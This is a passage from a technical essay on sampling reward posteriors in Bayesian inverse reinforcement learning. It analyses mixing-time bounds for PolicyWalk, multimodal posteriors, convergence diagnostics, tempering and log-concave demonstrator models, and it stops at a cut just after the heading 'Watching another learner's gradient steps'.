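When κ is small, a learner can sample the posterior without any Markov chain. Rejection sampling has three steps:

1. Draw a reward R from the prior.
2. Solve the decision process for R and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
3. Keep R with probability equal to its likelihood divided by M, a number that no reward's likelihood exceeds. Otherwise start again.

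The chance of drawing a reward and keeping it is proportional to prior times likelihood, so the kept rewards follow the posterior exactly. The method needs no grid, starting point or ε. With k actions, each choice probability is at most 1/(1 + (k−1)e^(−2κ/m)), and raising this bound to the power m gives a suitable M.

The expected number of tries is M divided by the average likelihood under the prior. Every likelihood is at least M/e^(4κ), so the expected number is at most e^(4κ), regardless of the number of states.

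For a uniform prior on the cube, a better estimate of the average lowers this to e^(3κ). The function f is convex and equals zero when all rewards are zero, so its average is at least zero. The logarithm of the normaliser is at most m log k + κ. The average log-likelihood is therefore at least −m log k − κ, while log M is at most −m log k + 2κ. These two bounds differ by 3κ, and the average likelihood is at least the exponential of the average log-likelihood.

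The same argument applied to the density in the published proof, without its normaliser, gives only e^κ tries. For κ = 10, that is about 22,000 tries, whereas the published bound has a factor of e⁴⁰.

Here are the guarantees for 16 states and ε = 0.01, with the lemma's unstated constant again set to 1:

| κ | Walk steps, published bound | Walk steps, corrected and tightened | Tries by rejection |
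|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 35,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 400 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

With 1,000 states, the two columns for the walk grow by a factor of about 3,900, and the last column stays the same. Each try takes much more computation than a step of PolicyWalk, because it solves the decision process from scratch. At κ = 10 and 16 states, this extra computation would probably cancel the advantage of drawing from the prior, but neither method is practical there. Drawing from the prior has a better guarantee than the walk wherever the walk's bound is small enough to use.

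Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a similar method, which they call the "simplest possible algorithm". It draws rewards from the prior and weights each by its likelihood, instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. They say the weighted average converges eventually, but warn that a guarantee for a finite number of draws needs stronger assumptions. A limit on κ is one such assumption, and it makes K weighted draws equivalent to at least K × e^(−3κ) independent ones. Their own model does not satisfy this assumption, because they also draw the rationality coefficient from a Gamma distribution, which has no upper limit. They suggest that a Metropolis sampler may be more efficient in practice if one can find a good way to propose moves.

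Rejection sampling works at small κ because the posterior is still close to the prior. The information gained from the demonstrations, measured as the relative entropy between posterior and prior, is at most 3κ. For κ = 10, this is 30 nats, or about 43 bits. In a problem with 1,000 states, each with an unknown reward, learning just the signs of the rewards would take 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore covers only demonstrations that carry little information in total, even when there are many of them.

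The proof of fast sampling requires bounded κ, so it cannot apply all the way to the limit described by posterior consistency, where the posterior concentrates on the true reward. As the posterior approaches that limit, the demonstrations favour the true reward over the alternatives by an ever larger factor, and κ grows without limit. The 18 demonstrations that typically brought the one-state example to odds of 100 to 1 already give κ = 180.

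### Infinite state spaces

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduce a faster approximate method in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and object to the theorem on other grounds. It requires a finite number of states, so it does not hold for an infinite state space. A learner can approximate such a space with a finite grid, but Chan and van der Schaar argue that the N² growth then quickly makes the bound vacuous. They say the learner is left with the usual difficulty of judging whether a Markov chain has converged, and must still take its steps one after another.

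The objection is correct about the theorem. Balancing a pole on a cart, one of the test problems, has four continuous state variables. Dividing each into 10 intervals gives N = 10,000 states and N² = 10⁸. Using 20 intervals gives 160,000 states and an N² of about 2.6 × 10¹⁰. Each step also has to update the action values of every state.

Still, the exponential factor in κ matters more to the bound than N² does. At κ = 10 the published factor is 2.4 × 10¹⁷, already far larger than either value of N². Because κ does not depend on N, refining the grid with the same demonstrations and the same range of rewards does not change this factor. Bounded rewards and a small κ would also allow rejection sampling on an infinite state space, provided that the learner could compute Q∗ for each reward it drew.

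The lemma's n is the number of reward parameters, which need not equal the number of states. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, each of the 81 cells has one of eight features, and the cell's reward is that feature's weight. If those weights ranged over a cube, n² would be 64 instead of 6,561, with the same κ. A finite list of features could also define rewards over an infinite state space. Chan and van der Schaar also object to this approach, because it restricts the reward to linear combinations of hand-designed features.

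The complaint they consider most important is that a decision process must be solved for every reward the sampler proposes. In a large environment, this can require hours of training, repeated thousands of times. Improving the mixing bound would not reduce this computation.

### A weak upper bound does not prove slow mixing

The theorem shows that, for the family of problems with bounded κ, the number of steps grows no faster than N² log(1/ε), even though the number of grid points grows exponentially with N. Outside that family, the theorem's upper limit on the number of steps is too large to be a useful guarantee, but the actual number may still be small.

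Suppose the expert makes one decision and then stays in an absorbing state whose reward depends on that choice. Each Q∗ is then a linear function of the rewards, because there are no later choices to make. The log-likelihood is exactly concave, since the normaliser contributes a concave term and f contributes a linear one, so the deficit is zero for any α and any number of demonstrations. The lemma gives 4N²κ² log(1/ε) steps, which grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. The general bound grows exponentially because it uses only the size of κ and ignores the shape of the posterior.

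Experiments also suggest that the walk can work at values of κ far above those the theorem covers. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) ran PolicyWalk on a grid world of nine cells, with a goal worth 10 and a dangerous cell worth −30. They used 50 demonstration steps and, by default, α = 3. Their Gaussian prior has no Rmax, but a cube that contains the true rewards needs an Rmax of at least 30. That makes κ at least 4,500 before dividing by 1−γ, so the published bound contains a factor of at least e^(18,000), a number with more than 7,800 digits.

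They drew a million samples. For each of the nine rewards, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between PolicyWalk's samples and those from their own sampler. Their sampler had also passed a standard convergence check. This is better evidence than the 2007 scatter plots because it covers every reward and compares two different algorithms. But the test treats each reward separately, and both samplers could have missed the same region.

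Bajgar and colleagues also measured how PolicyWalk's running time grows. They report the time per effective sample, meaning the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would provide:

| States | Seconds per effective sample |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 9.00 |
| 144 | 246.43 |

The time grows roughly as N^1.7 from 9 to 36 states and as N^2.4 from 36 to 144. Both rates are slower than the N³ growth in arithmetic operations that follows from the theorem, but the exponent is rising, and three sizes are too few to establish the trend.

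Brown and Niekum's experiments fall even further outside the theorem's assumptions. For error-free demonstrations they set α to 100, and they report that earlier work used values between 25 and 500. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a single 100-step trajectory gives κ = 100,000. They sampled the eight feature weights with a modified PolicyWalk and used the samples to calculate upper bounds on a policy's loss. In one comparison over 200 random grid worlds, the bound set at the 95th percentile of the posterior loss held 98% of the time. A chain stuck among a few favourable rewards would probably have set the bound too low more often. The result is only indirect evidence about the sampling, because a chain can give a safe bound without reproducing the posterior accurately.

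None of these experiments rules out slow mixing on other problems. To prove that the walk mixes slowly, one must establish a lower bound on the number of steps by finding a bottleneck in a particular posterior, such as a region of very low probability between two peaks.

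## Reward posteriors with several peaks

A single fork in the expert's path can produce a posterior with a bottleneck. Suppose an expert accepts a penalty to reach a junction, and the observer does not see which way it turns. Some reward beyond the junction must outweigh the penalty, but it could lie on either side. The posterior then has a peak for each explanation and very little probability between them.

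### Convex action values

Q∗ is convex in the reward because it is the maximum of the linear functions Qπ. Choi and Kim prove convexity for both Q∗ and V∗. The log-likelihood of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is α times the summed values of the demonstrated actions, minus the logarithm of the normaliser, so it is the difference of two convex functions. The subtracted term makes the log-likelihood more concave, but the first term makes it less concave whenever the value of a demonstrated action depends on a choice the expert makes later.

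Suppose an expert turns down a safe payoff of 2 to reach a point where it can collect either r₁ or r₂. The likelihood depends only on the larger of the two. The rewards (2, 0) and (0, 2) both explain the sacrifice, but their midpoint (1, 1) does not. A log-concave density cannot have this shape, because its value at a midpoint is never below the lower of the two endpoint values. With standard normal priors on r₁ and r₂ and α = 5, the posterior has peaks near (2.07, 0) and (0, 2.07). Every path between them crosses the line r₁ = r₂, where the density is at most 15% of its height at the peaks.

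With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has at most one peak per policy. Among the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, Q∗ equals that policy's Qπ, so it is linear in the reward and the log-likelihood is concave. Choi and Kim describe each such set of rewards by linear inequalities, so the set is convex. A limit of one peak per policy is weak, since N states with k actions each allow kᴺ policies.

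### Two corridors

The following example is not from the literature, but its lower bound takes only a few lines to prove. An expert can take a known payoff d or enter a junction that leads to two corridors, each with d states. The rewards of the corridor states are undiscounted and have independent standard normal priors. The observer sees the expert enter the junction instead of taking the payoff, but sees nothing after that.

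If the expert is perfectly rational, the better corridor must be worth at least d. Write S₁ and S₂ for the total rewards of the two corridors. The posterior is then the prior restricted to rewards with S₁ ≥ d or S₂ ≥ d. Each total has standard deviation √d, so under the prior a given corridor reaches d with probability p, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √d. At least one corridor reaches d with probability 2p − p², and dividing by this gives the posterior:

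| Which corridors reach d | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Only corridor 1 | (1−p)/(2−p) |
| Only corridor 2 | (1−p)/(2−p) |
| Both | p/(2−p) |

A sampler that changes one reward at a time may start where only corridor 1 reaches d. It cannot lower corridor 1 below d until it has raised corridor 2 to d, because otherwise neither corridor would justify the expert's decision and the posterior would be zero. Every switch between the two explanations therefore passes through rewards for which both corridors reach d.

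In the long run the walk enters the "only corridor 1" region as often as it leaves, and it can enter only from the "both" region. The probability of such an entry on any one step is at most the probability of being in "both", which is p/(2−p). Dividing by the probability of "only corridor 1" bounds the conductance, the walk's chance of escaping its worst region in one step:

φ ≤ p/(1−p)

A theorem in Wu's lecture course *18.445 Introduction to Stochastic Processes* (2015) puts the mixing time, for a total variation distance of 1/4, at 1/(4φ) or more. The lecture notes *Lower Bounds on Mixing* contain a short proof. Start the walk from the posterior restricted to one region that holds at most half of the probability. Its distance from the full posterior is then at least 1/2. Each step can reduce that distance by at most the region's escape probability, so getting down to 1/4 takes at least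 1/(4φ) steps. For the corridors this is (1−p)/(4p):

| d | Unknown rewards | p | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 185 |
| 25 | 50 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 870,000 |
| 49 | 98 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The bound grows roughly as e^(d/2), so it is exponential in the number of states. The same bound holds for samplers that take larger steps, even redrawing a whole corridor at once, provided that no step changes both corridors.

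A stuck chain can also mislead the apprentice. For d = 25, each corridor is worth 13.0 on average under the full posterior, because the observer does not know which one the expert wanted. An apprentice that has to choose without knowing this should take the payoff of 25. But a chain stuck where only corridor 1 reaches d gives that corridor an average of 25.9. The apprentice would then enter corridor 1 and get 12 less on average than if it had taken the payoff.

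The example does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, since perfect rationality makes κ infinite. If the prior is right, an expert facing this choice with d = 25 would enter the junction about once in 1.7 million problems, so a learner is likely to encounter such data only when its prior is badly wrong. Drawing rewards from the prior until one fits would take 1.7 million tries on average, only twice the lower bound for the walk.

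The proof also depends on the expert being perfectly rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert may enter the junction by mistake, so the walk can cross through rewards for which neither corridor reaches d. The log-density still dips between the peaks. For a perfectly rational expert, the log-density of the two totals falls by about d/2 on the way across. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with α = 1 and one demonstration, the easiest crossing is at S₁ = S₂ = d/2, where the prior lowers the log-density by d/4 and the likelihood lowers it by d/2. At a peak, the two together lower it by d/2, so the dip is about d/4. At α = 2, or after two demonstrations at α = 1, the dip is again about d/2. This suggests that the walk still slows exponentially with d, but it is not a proof.

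### Evidence from published work

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) remark that the posterior in IRL problems is "typically multimodal", and they use this to argue for the posterior mean over the single most probable reward. They give no example or count of peaks. Yet their theorem covers only posteriors whose dips between peaks stay within a constant factor. The mean also represents the corridor posterior poorly, because under the mean reward neither corridor is worth entering.

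Choi and Kim search for the most probable reward by gradient ascent, and they warn that this may find only a local optimum. In their experiments, the local optima usually led to better policies than the posterior mean. On a 24 × 24 grid world with 36 reward weights and a Gaussian prior, the policy loss was 0.16 for the local optimum and 2.21 for the posterior mean. But they computed the mean with a Markov chain, so a chain that had not mixed could account for part of the gap.

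The most exact result concerns a related problem. In *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) study a learner that observes rewards and is uncertain about Q∗. The Bellman equations, which contain a maximum over the next action, relate the rewards to Q∗. They prove that the posterior over Q∗ is a mixture of truncated Gaussians when each state-action pair has a separate unknown and the prior and noise are Gaussian. Each component corresponds to one choice of best actions in the states that the observed actions can lead to. Once those actions are fixed, the maximum becomes linear in Q∗, and the component is a Gaussian cut off where another action would become best.

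This is the same mechanism as in the corridors, though a mixture of truncated Gaussians need not have several peaks, because neighbouring pieces can merge into one peak. Ho and colleagues calculated the exact probability of each policy on a small benchmark and compared it with the output of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They ran the sampler for 2,000 iterations per episode, half of them for tuning. At the smallest noise setting, the exact posterior concentrated on the optimal policy, but the sampler did not find that policy reliably. They attribute this to the thinness of the region that holds the probability, so separate peaks may not be the cause.

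### What the usual diagnostics miss

Practitioners normally judge convergence by running several chains and comparing them. The most widely used statistic is R-hat. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, describe the standard form and improve on it. For some quantity of interest, such as one state's reward, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. With n draws per chain,

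R-hat = √( ((n−1)/n × W + V) / W ).

If all the chains cover the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If they cover different regions, V is large. The standard form also splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which helps detect a chain that is still drifting. Vehtari and colleagues apply the formula to ranks instead of raw values, and also to distances from the median, to detect problems that heavy tails or unequal spreads would otherwise mask. They recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01.

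Effective sample size (ESS) estimates how many independent draws would give an equally accurate average:

ESS = total draws / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ), summing over t = 1, 2, …,

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. Vehtari and colleagues ask for at least 400 and combine information from all the chains in estimating ρₜ. When the chains are stuck in different peaks, their estimate falls to about the number of peaks found.

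Suppose four chains sample the corridor posterior with d = 25, and all start where only corridor 1 reaches d. Until one crosses, all four explore the same half of the posterior, so R-hat approaches 1 and ESS grows in proportion to run length. If two chains start on each side instead, R-hat is about 4 for the total reward of a corridor. For the reward of a single state, it is only about 1.15, because the peaks differ by about one standard deviation in any one reward. This only just exceeds an older threshold of 1.1, so it helps to monitor sums of rewards, such as the values of a few policies, as well as the rewards themselves.

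Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran this kind of test on a target made of two well-separated Gaussians of equal weight. Four gradient-guided chains started in the same Gaussian and ran for 20,000 steps each. Over 30 repetitions, the highest R-hat was 1.0023 and the lowest ESS was 4,858, yet the chains missed half of the target. More chains would not have changed this, because comparing chains can reveal only their disagreement with one another. Their average squared error also includes an error they all share.

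Matsui Smola also proves that no finite list of such checks can certify convergence. For any list, some chain with the right long-run distribution passes every check at every finite time without having converged. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, had already proved a computational counterpart for every possible diagnostic. Even when the chain is guaranteed to mix in polynomial time, distinguishing a chain that is close to its long-run distribution at step t from one that is still far from it at some constant multiple of t is as hard as problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Both are worst-case results, so convergence could still be proved for a specific posterior, which is why a mixing theorem would be worth having.

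Reports of mixing in reward learning sometimes rest on limited evidence. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) plots the path of one chain for three randomly chosen weights out of 65 and describes them as appearing "to be rapidly mixing". That may well be right, since the likelihood comes from preferences between trajectories and does not involve Q∗. But the plots would look just as good if the chain were trapped in one region of the posterior.

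### Remedies and their limits

Vehtari and colleagues advise starting the chains from a diverse set of points. In the corridor example, if each start is independent and equally likely to land in either peak, four starts all land in the same peak with probability 1 in 8, and eight starts with probability 1 in 128. If only 1% of starts lead to a peak, four chains miss it 96% of the time. Finding both peaks does not show how much probability each one holds. If three chains are stuck in corridor 1 and a fourth is stuck in corridor 2, the pooled sample gives corridor 1 a weight of 75%, regardless of its posterior probability.

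Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to propose changes to all the rewards at once, so the corridor bound does not apply directly. But where only corridor 1 reaches d, the gradient for corridor 2's rewards comes from the prior alone and points back towards zero. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, studied an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the convergence rates of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and an ordinary random walk both fall like e^(−1/(2σ²)), because the gradient inside one peak carries no useful information about the other.

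Mangoubi and colleagues also derive a formula under which conductance grows at most in proportion to the length T of each trajectory. The same argument applies to the corridor posterior if trajectories bounce off the edge of the allowed region. For d = 25, it gives a mixing time of at least 470,000/T steps. Even with T = 1.6, which is long enough to refresh an unconstrained standard normal reward almost completely, the sampler needs at least about 300,000 steps. They expect gradients to help when the slow part is crossing one long, thin peak.

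Bajgar and colleagues defend Markov chain methods by arguing that they make no assumptions about the posterior's shape and, given enough compute, sample from the true posterior. This is correct in the limit, but a sampler that changes one reward at a time needs at least 2 × 10¹¹ steps for corridors with d = 49.

Parallel tempering runs copies of the chain on flattened versions of the target and lets neighbouring copies swap positions. The flattest copy moves easily between peaks, and swaps carry the positions it reaches to the copy that samples the real target. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one can flatten the likelihood by lowering α, which models the expert as less rational. Every copy has to solve for Q∗ at its own rewards, which multiplies the computation needed for planning.

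Son (2026), in *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures*, proves that tempering can sample from a target proportional to exp(−U/ε), where U has several wells, in a number of steps that grows at most as (1/ε)¹¹, up to constants. Ordinary local methods need a number that grows exponentially in 1/ε. The theorem assumes that every well keeps a non-negligible share of the probability at all the temperatures used, and it absorbs the effect of dimension into a constant. The exponent is also too high for the bound to be of much practical use. With all constants set to 1, (1/ε)¹¹ is smaller than e^(1/ε) only once 1/ε exceeds about 41.

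Dimension is the main concern for reward posteriors, since each state can add a dimension. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, give conditions under which tempering mixes rapidly. These are easiest to meet when the peaks are mirror images, as with the two equal corridors. According to *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Woodard, Schmidler and Huber also proved that tempering slows exponentially with dimension when the peaks have different variances. Corridors of different lengths could cause a similar slowdown, because a flattened posterior may give almost all its weight to one of them.

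If the observer sees a perfectly rational expert turn into corridor 1, the rewards must satisfy S₁ ≥ d and S₁ ≥ S₂. These inequalities are linear, so the allowed region is convex, and a Gaussian prior restricted to it is log-concave with a single peak. The same holds whenever the demonstrations reveal a perfectly rational expert's whole policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) uses this to turn the search for the most probable reward into a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

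For a Boltzmann-rational expert, recording the turn nearly removes the wrong peak, though it does not make the posterior exactly log-concave. If corridor 2 were worth d to the expert and corridor 1 were worth nothing, the expert would turn into corridor 1 with probability of about e^(−αd), or about 10⁻¹¹ for α = 1 and d = 25.

A complete record of a demonstration is not always available. For example, a robot that learns to sort vegetables by watching a worker will miss some steps whenever another worker blocks its camera. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) handles such gaps by summing the likelihood over the possible hidden states and actions. Different ways of filling a gap can favour different rewards, so the sum can have several peaks. The method then uses gradient ascent from a sampled starting point, so it may reach the lower of two peaks.

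## Demonstrator models for which fast sampling can be proved

A posterior built on Q∗ can have several peaks when an observed action depends on later choices that the observer does not see. A small change to the demonstrator model removes this problem for some complete trajectories. Asking people to compare trajectories avoids it, because the likelihood of a comparison does not involve future choices.

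### Maximum-entropy demonstrators

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes now but values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. A maximum-entropy demonstrator expects to keep choosing at random. It maximises its total reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular formulation of IRL. For a task of H steps, its values satisfy

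Qₜ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′

Vₜ(s) = (1/α) log Σ exp(α Qₜ(s,b)), summing over actions b

with V = 0 after the last step. The demonstrator picks a with probability exp(α(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s))). Suppose the reward is linear in known features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ lists n features and w holds n unknown weights.

If transitions are deterministic, Qₜ(sₜ,aₜ) is simply r(sₜ,aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). The log-probability of each observed action is then α times r(sₜ,aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ). In the sum over a complete trajectory, every V except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

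log P(trajectory | w) = α [w·Φ − V₁(s₁)],

where Φ is the total of the features along the trajectory. The first term is linear in w. The second contains V₁(s₁), which equals 1/α times the logarithm of a sum of exp(α w·Φ′) over every trajectory that could start at s₁. Such a function is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the original maximum-entropy model in the same form, as a linear term minus log Z, where Z is that sum.

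The posterior stays log-concave under a uniform prior on a convex region, a Gaussian prior or a Laplacian prior, but not under a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of its range.

Applegate and Kannan's lemma now applies with a deficit of zero. One example has eight weights between −1 and 1, one active feature per step, α = 1, and five trajectories of 20 steps each. Changing the weights by at most Δ changes each trajectory's log-likelihood by at most 40Δ, so L = 200. If the lemma's unstated constant is 1, the grid walk needs about 12 million steps for ε = 0.01.

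A complete record also helps with the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. For this demonstrator, the sum leaves a remainder at every state after the first, equal to the difference between α times the best Q∗ and the logarithm of the normaliser. With k actions, this difference is at most log k, so the deficit for one trajectory is at most (H−1) log k, however large α and the rewards are. But for 20 steps and four actions, this bound is about 26, and the lemma's factor e²ᵇ is still about 10²³.

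### Random transitions and incomplete records

When transitions are random, Qₜ contains the average of Vₜ₊₁ over the possible next states, while the next term in the sum subtracts Vₜ₊₁ at the state that actually occurred. These no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Σ T(sₜ,aₜ,s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

With random transitions, the log-likelihood becomes α [w·Φ − V₁(s₁) − Σ δₜ], where δₜ is positive when the demonstrator reaches a better state than average. Each δₜ has mean zero, so the expected log-likelihood is still concave. In a finite data set, however, the δₜ terms do not average out exactly, and −δₜ contains a convex term, so the log-likelihood itself may not be concave. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives this decomposition and proves that the likelihood at a point between two rewards can be lower than at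 both of them.

For example, a demonstrator with α = 1 can take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to a dead end worth 0 or to a state x, where the demonstrator chooses between unknown rewards r₁ and r₂. The observer sees the demonstrator gamble once and reach the dead end. The record is complete, but it contains no choice between r₁ and r₂ because the gamble happened not to lead to x.

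| Rewards at x (r₁, r₂) | Likelihood | Value without the luck term |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| (2, 2) | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| (0, 4) | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0) | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The likelihood is lower at (2, 2) than at (4, 0) or (0, 4), so it has the same dip as the corridor posterior.

More data makes the dip less important here. Suppose 100 demonstrations include 60 gambles, of which 34 reach the dead end and 26 reach x. At rewards with r₁ = r₂, the log-likelihood curves upwards towards unequal rewards only if the model gives the gamble a probability below (34 − 26)/100, or 8%. Rewards that make the gamble this unlikely are very improbable after 60 gambles in 100 demonstrations. This is only one example, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether maximising the likelihood is computationally tractable under random transitions.

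One could also drop the luck term and use α [w·Φ − V₁(s₁)] whatever the transitions are. This is the objective of min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus. It is always concave, so a sampler could draw quickly from the density it defines, but that density is the posterior only if the transitions are deterministic. In the last column of the table, this density gives more weight to low rewards at x, because it treats the demonstrator's bad luck as evidence that it did not want to go there. Over many demonstrations the luck averages out and the peak approaches the right reward. The samples would still understate the uncertainty, because the width of the density doesn't include the error that random transitions add to the estimate.

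The original maximum-entropy model avoids the luck term in a different way, by giving each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its reward. This probability is also log-concave in w, but the model describes a demonstrator that can influence chance. With rewards of (4, 0) in the example, this demonstrator gambles 91% of the time instead of 73%, and when it gambles it reaches x 98% of the time, although the real chance is 50%. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories creates a bias towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. They recommend the version with Qₜ and Vₜ above whenever transitions are random.

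Cutting a trajectory short also breaks concavity, even when transitions are deterministic. If the recording stops after step h, the sum ends with +Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁), a convex term that no other term cancels. The same happens with isolated state-action pairs, which Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood takes as data. With discounting, an episode that ends in an absorbing state with a single linear reward still has a concave log-likelihood, because the extra terms, −(1−γ)V(sₜ), are concave.

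### Preferences between trajectories

In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum replace the likelihood of actions with a likelihood of comparisons. If someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i, the model gives that preference the probability

exp(α w·Φⱼ) / (exp(α w·Φᵢ) + exp(α w·Φⱼ)).

The log-likelihood of a preference for trajectory j over trajectory i is −log(1 + exp(−α w·(Φⱼ − Φᵢ))), as in logistic regression, and it is concave in w. The formula uses only the feature totals of the two trajectories, so random transitions and early stopping do not matter, and evaluating it requires no planning.

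Brown and Niekum used this likelihood to learn rewards for five Atari games from screen images. They first trained a neural network on preferences, then froze all but the last layer, which has 65 weights. For each game they had 12 imperfect demonstrations and compared every pair, 66 in total. They then ran a Metropolis chain with a uniform prior. Each proposal added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight and then rescaled the weights so that their absolute values summed to one. Running the chain for 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop. They estimated that a single sample in standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training.

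They judged mixing from plots of three weights in one game, Breakout. The step size also makes good mixing plausible. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.015, and a proposal changes a weight of that size by about a third. If the posterior were flat, around 20 accepted steps would move a weight by its typical size, but this calculation ignores the posterior's actual shape.

Log-concavity alone is not enough to prove fast sampling, because the weights do not range over a convex set. Their absolute values must sum to one, which rules out zero, the midpoint between w and −w. On such a set, a concave log-likelihood can have several peaks. Brown and Niekum allow a tie between two trajectories to be recorded as two preferences, one in each direction. Suppose there are two weights, α = 1, and a tied pair whose totals differ by 10 in the first feature and agree in the second. The likelihood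 is highest at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the first weight is zero. To move between them, the chain must pass through (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where the likelihood is about 5,500 times lower.

The rescaling also breaks the proposal symmetry that the Metropolis rule relies on. A proposal from w to w′ is as likely as the reverse only if the two vectors have the same Euclidean length, and vectors with the same sum of absolute values can differ in length. With no data and small steps, the chain settles close to a uniform distribution over directions, which favours evenly spread weights more than a uniform distribution over the surface does. That may be a reasonable prior, but it isn't the stated one, and 66 comparisons may not be enough to outweigh it when there are 65 weights to estimate.

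Letting the weights' absolute values sum to one or less would solve both problems. The domain would then be convex, and the sampler could use ordinary symmetric proposals and reject any that leave it. The posterior would change, because the data would also affect the estimate of the weights' overall size.

The tails of the posterior matter in this application. Brown and Niekum tested a Breakout policy that never releases the ball and so scores nothing. Its average return over the sampled rewards was 6,256, far higher than for any properly trained policy, apparently because the learned rewards were slightly positive for every time step survived. The fifth percentile was −135, lower than for any other policy they tested, which revealed the problem. They also found the posterior less useful for ranking policies in some other games, and suspect that the frozen features had overfitted the rankings.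 Faster mixing would not help with that, because the samples reflect uncertainty only about the last layer.

### Current bounds for log-concave sampling

Kook and Vempala (2024), in *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion*, prove a bound that, unlike Applegate and Kannan's, does not depend on how steep the log-density is. Their sampler needs only a program that evaluates the log-density up to a constant, a central point, and a number R that bounds the root-mean-square distance from that point. The units must be such that the region of high density contains a ball of radius 1. The number of evaluations is then of order

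n² × max(R², n),

up to logarithmic factors. The previous best bound was n³R². When R² is of order n, the new one is n³, or about 275,000 for 65 weights before the constants and logarithms. If the density is long and thin, a preliminary algorithm rescales it so that R² is of order n, and the cost of doing so depends only on powers of log R.

The sampler adds one coordinate t to the weights, which turns the problem into sampling a simple exponential density on a convex region. Each step adds Gaussian noise to the current point, then draws from a shifted Gaussian centred on the result, repeating the draw until it lands inside the region. To find a good starting point, the algorithm works through a sequence of intermediate densities, beginning with an easy one to sample. No event is more than e^ε times as likely under the sampler as under the target, which is a stronger guarantee than closeness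 in total variation, so an event with a posterior probability of one in a million stays about that rare in the samples.

This theorem requires exact log-concavity, so it covers preferences on a convex domain and complete maximum-entropy trajectories under deterministic transitions. One evaluation for 66 preferences takes 66 dot products, whereas each evaluation for a maximum-entropy demonstrator requires solving for V₁.

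The theorem also doesn't cover samplers that change one weight at a time, as PolicyWalk does. *A mixing time bound for Gibbs sampling from log-smooth log-concave distributions* (Wadia, 2024) analyzes one such sampler, the Gibbs sampler, which picks a coordinate at random and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. Wadia assumes that the size of the log-density's curvature lies between two positive limits, and that the starting density is at most a fixed multiple of the target density everywhere. The number of steps needed is then at most of order C²n^7.5, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the ratio of the two limits.

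Preferences with a Gaussian prior meet the curvature condition. If the prior has standard deviation σ in each weight, C is at most 1 + (α²σ²/4) Σ ‖Φⱼ − Φᵢ‖², summing over the comparisons. For 66 comparisons with feature differences of length 10, and α = σ = 1, C is at most 1,651. With 65 weights, Wadia's bound is about 10²⁰ steps. She notes that Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella have independently proved a bound that grows only in proportion to C and n, which would be about 100,000 steps here. The gap shows how pessimistic a correct polynomial bound can be, although both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and Wadia says that technical differences make the two results hard to compare directly.

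### Watching another learner's gradient steps

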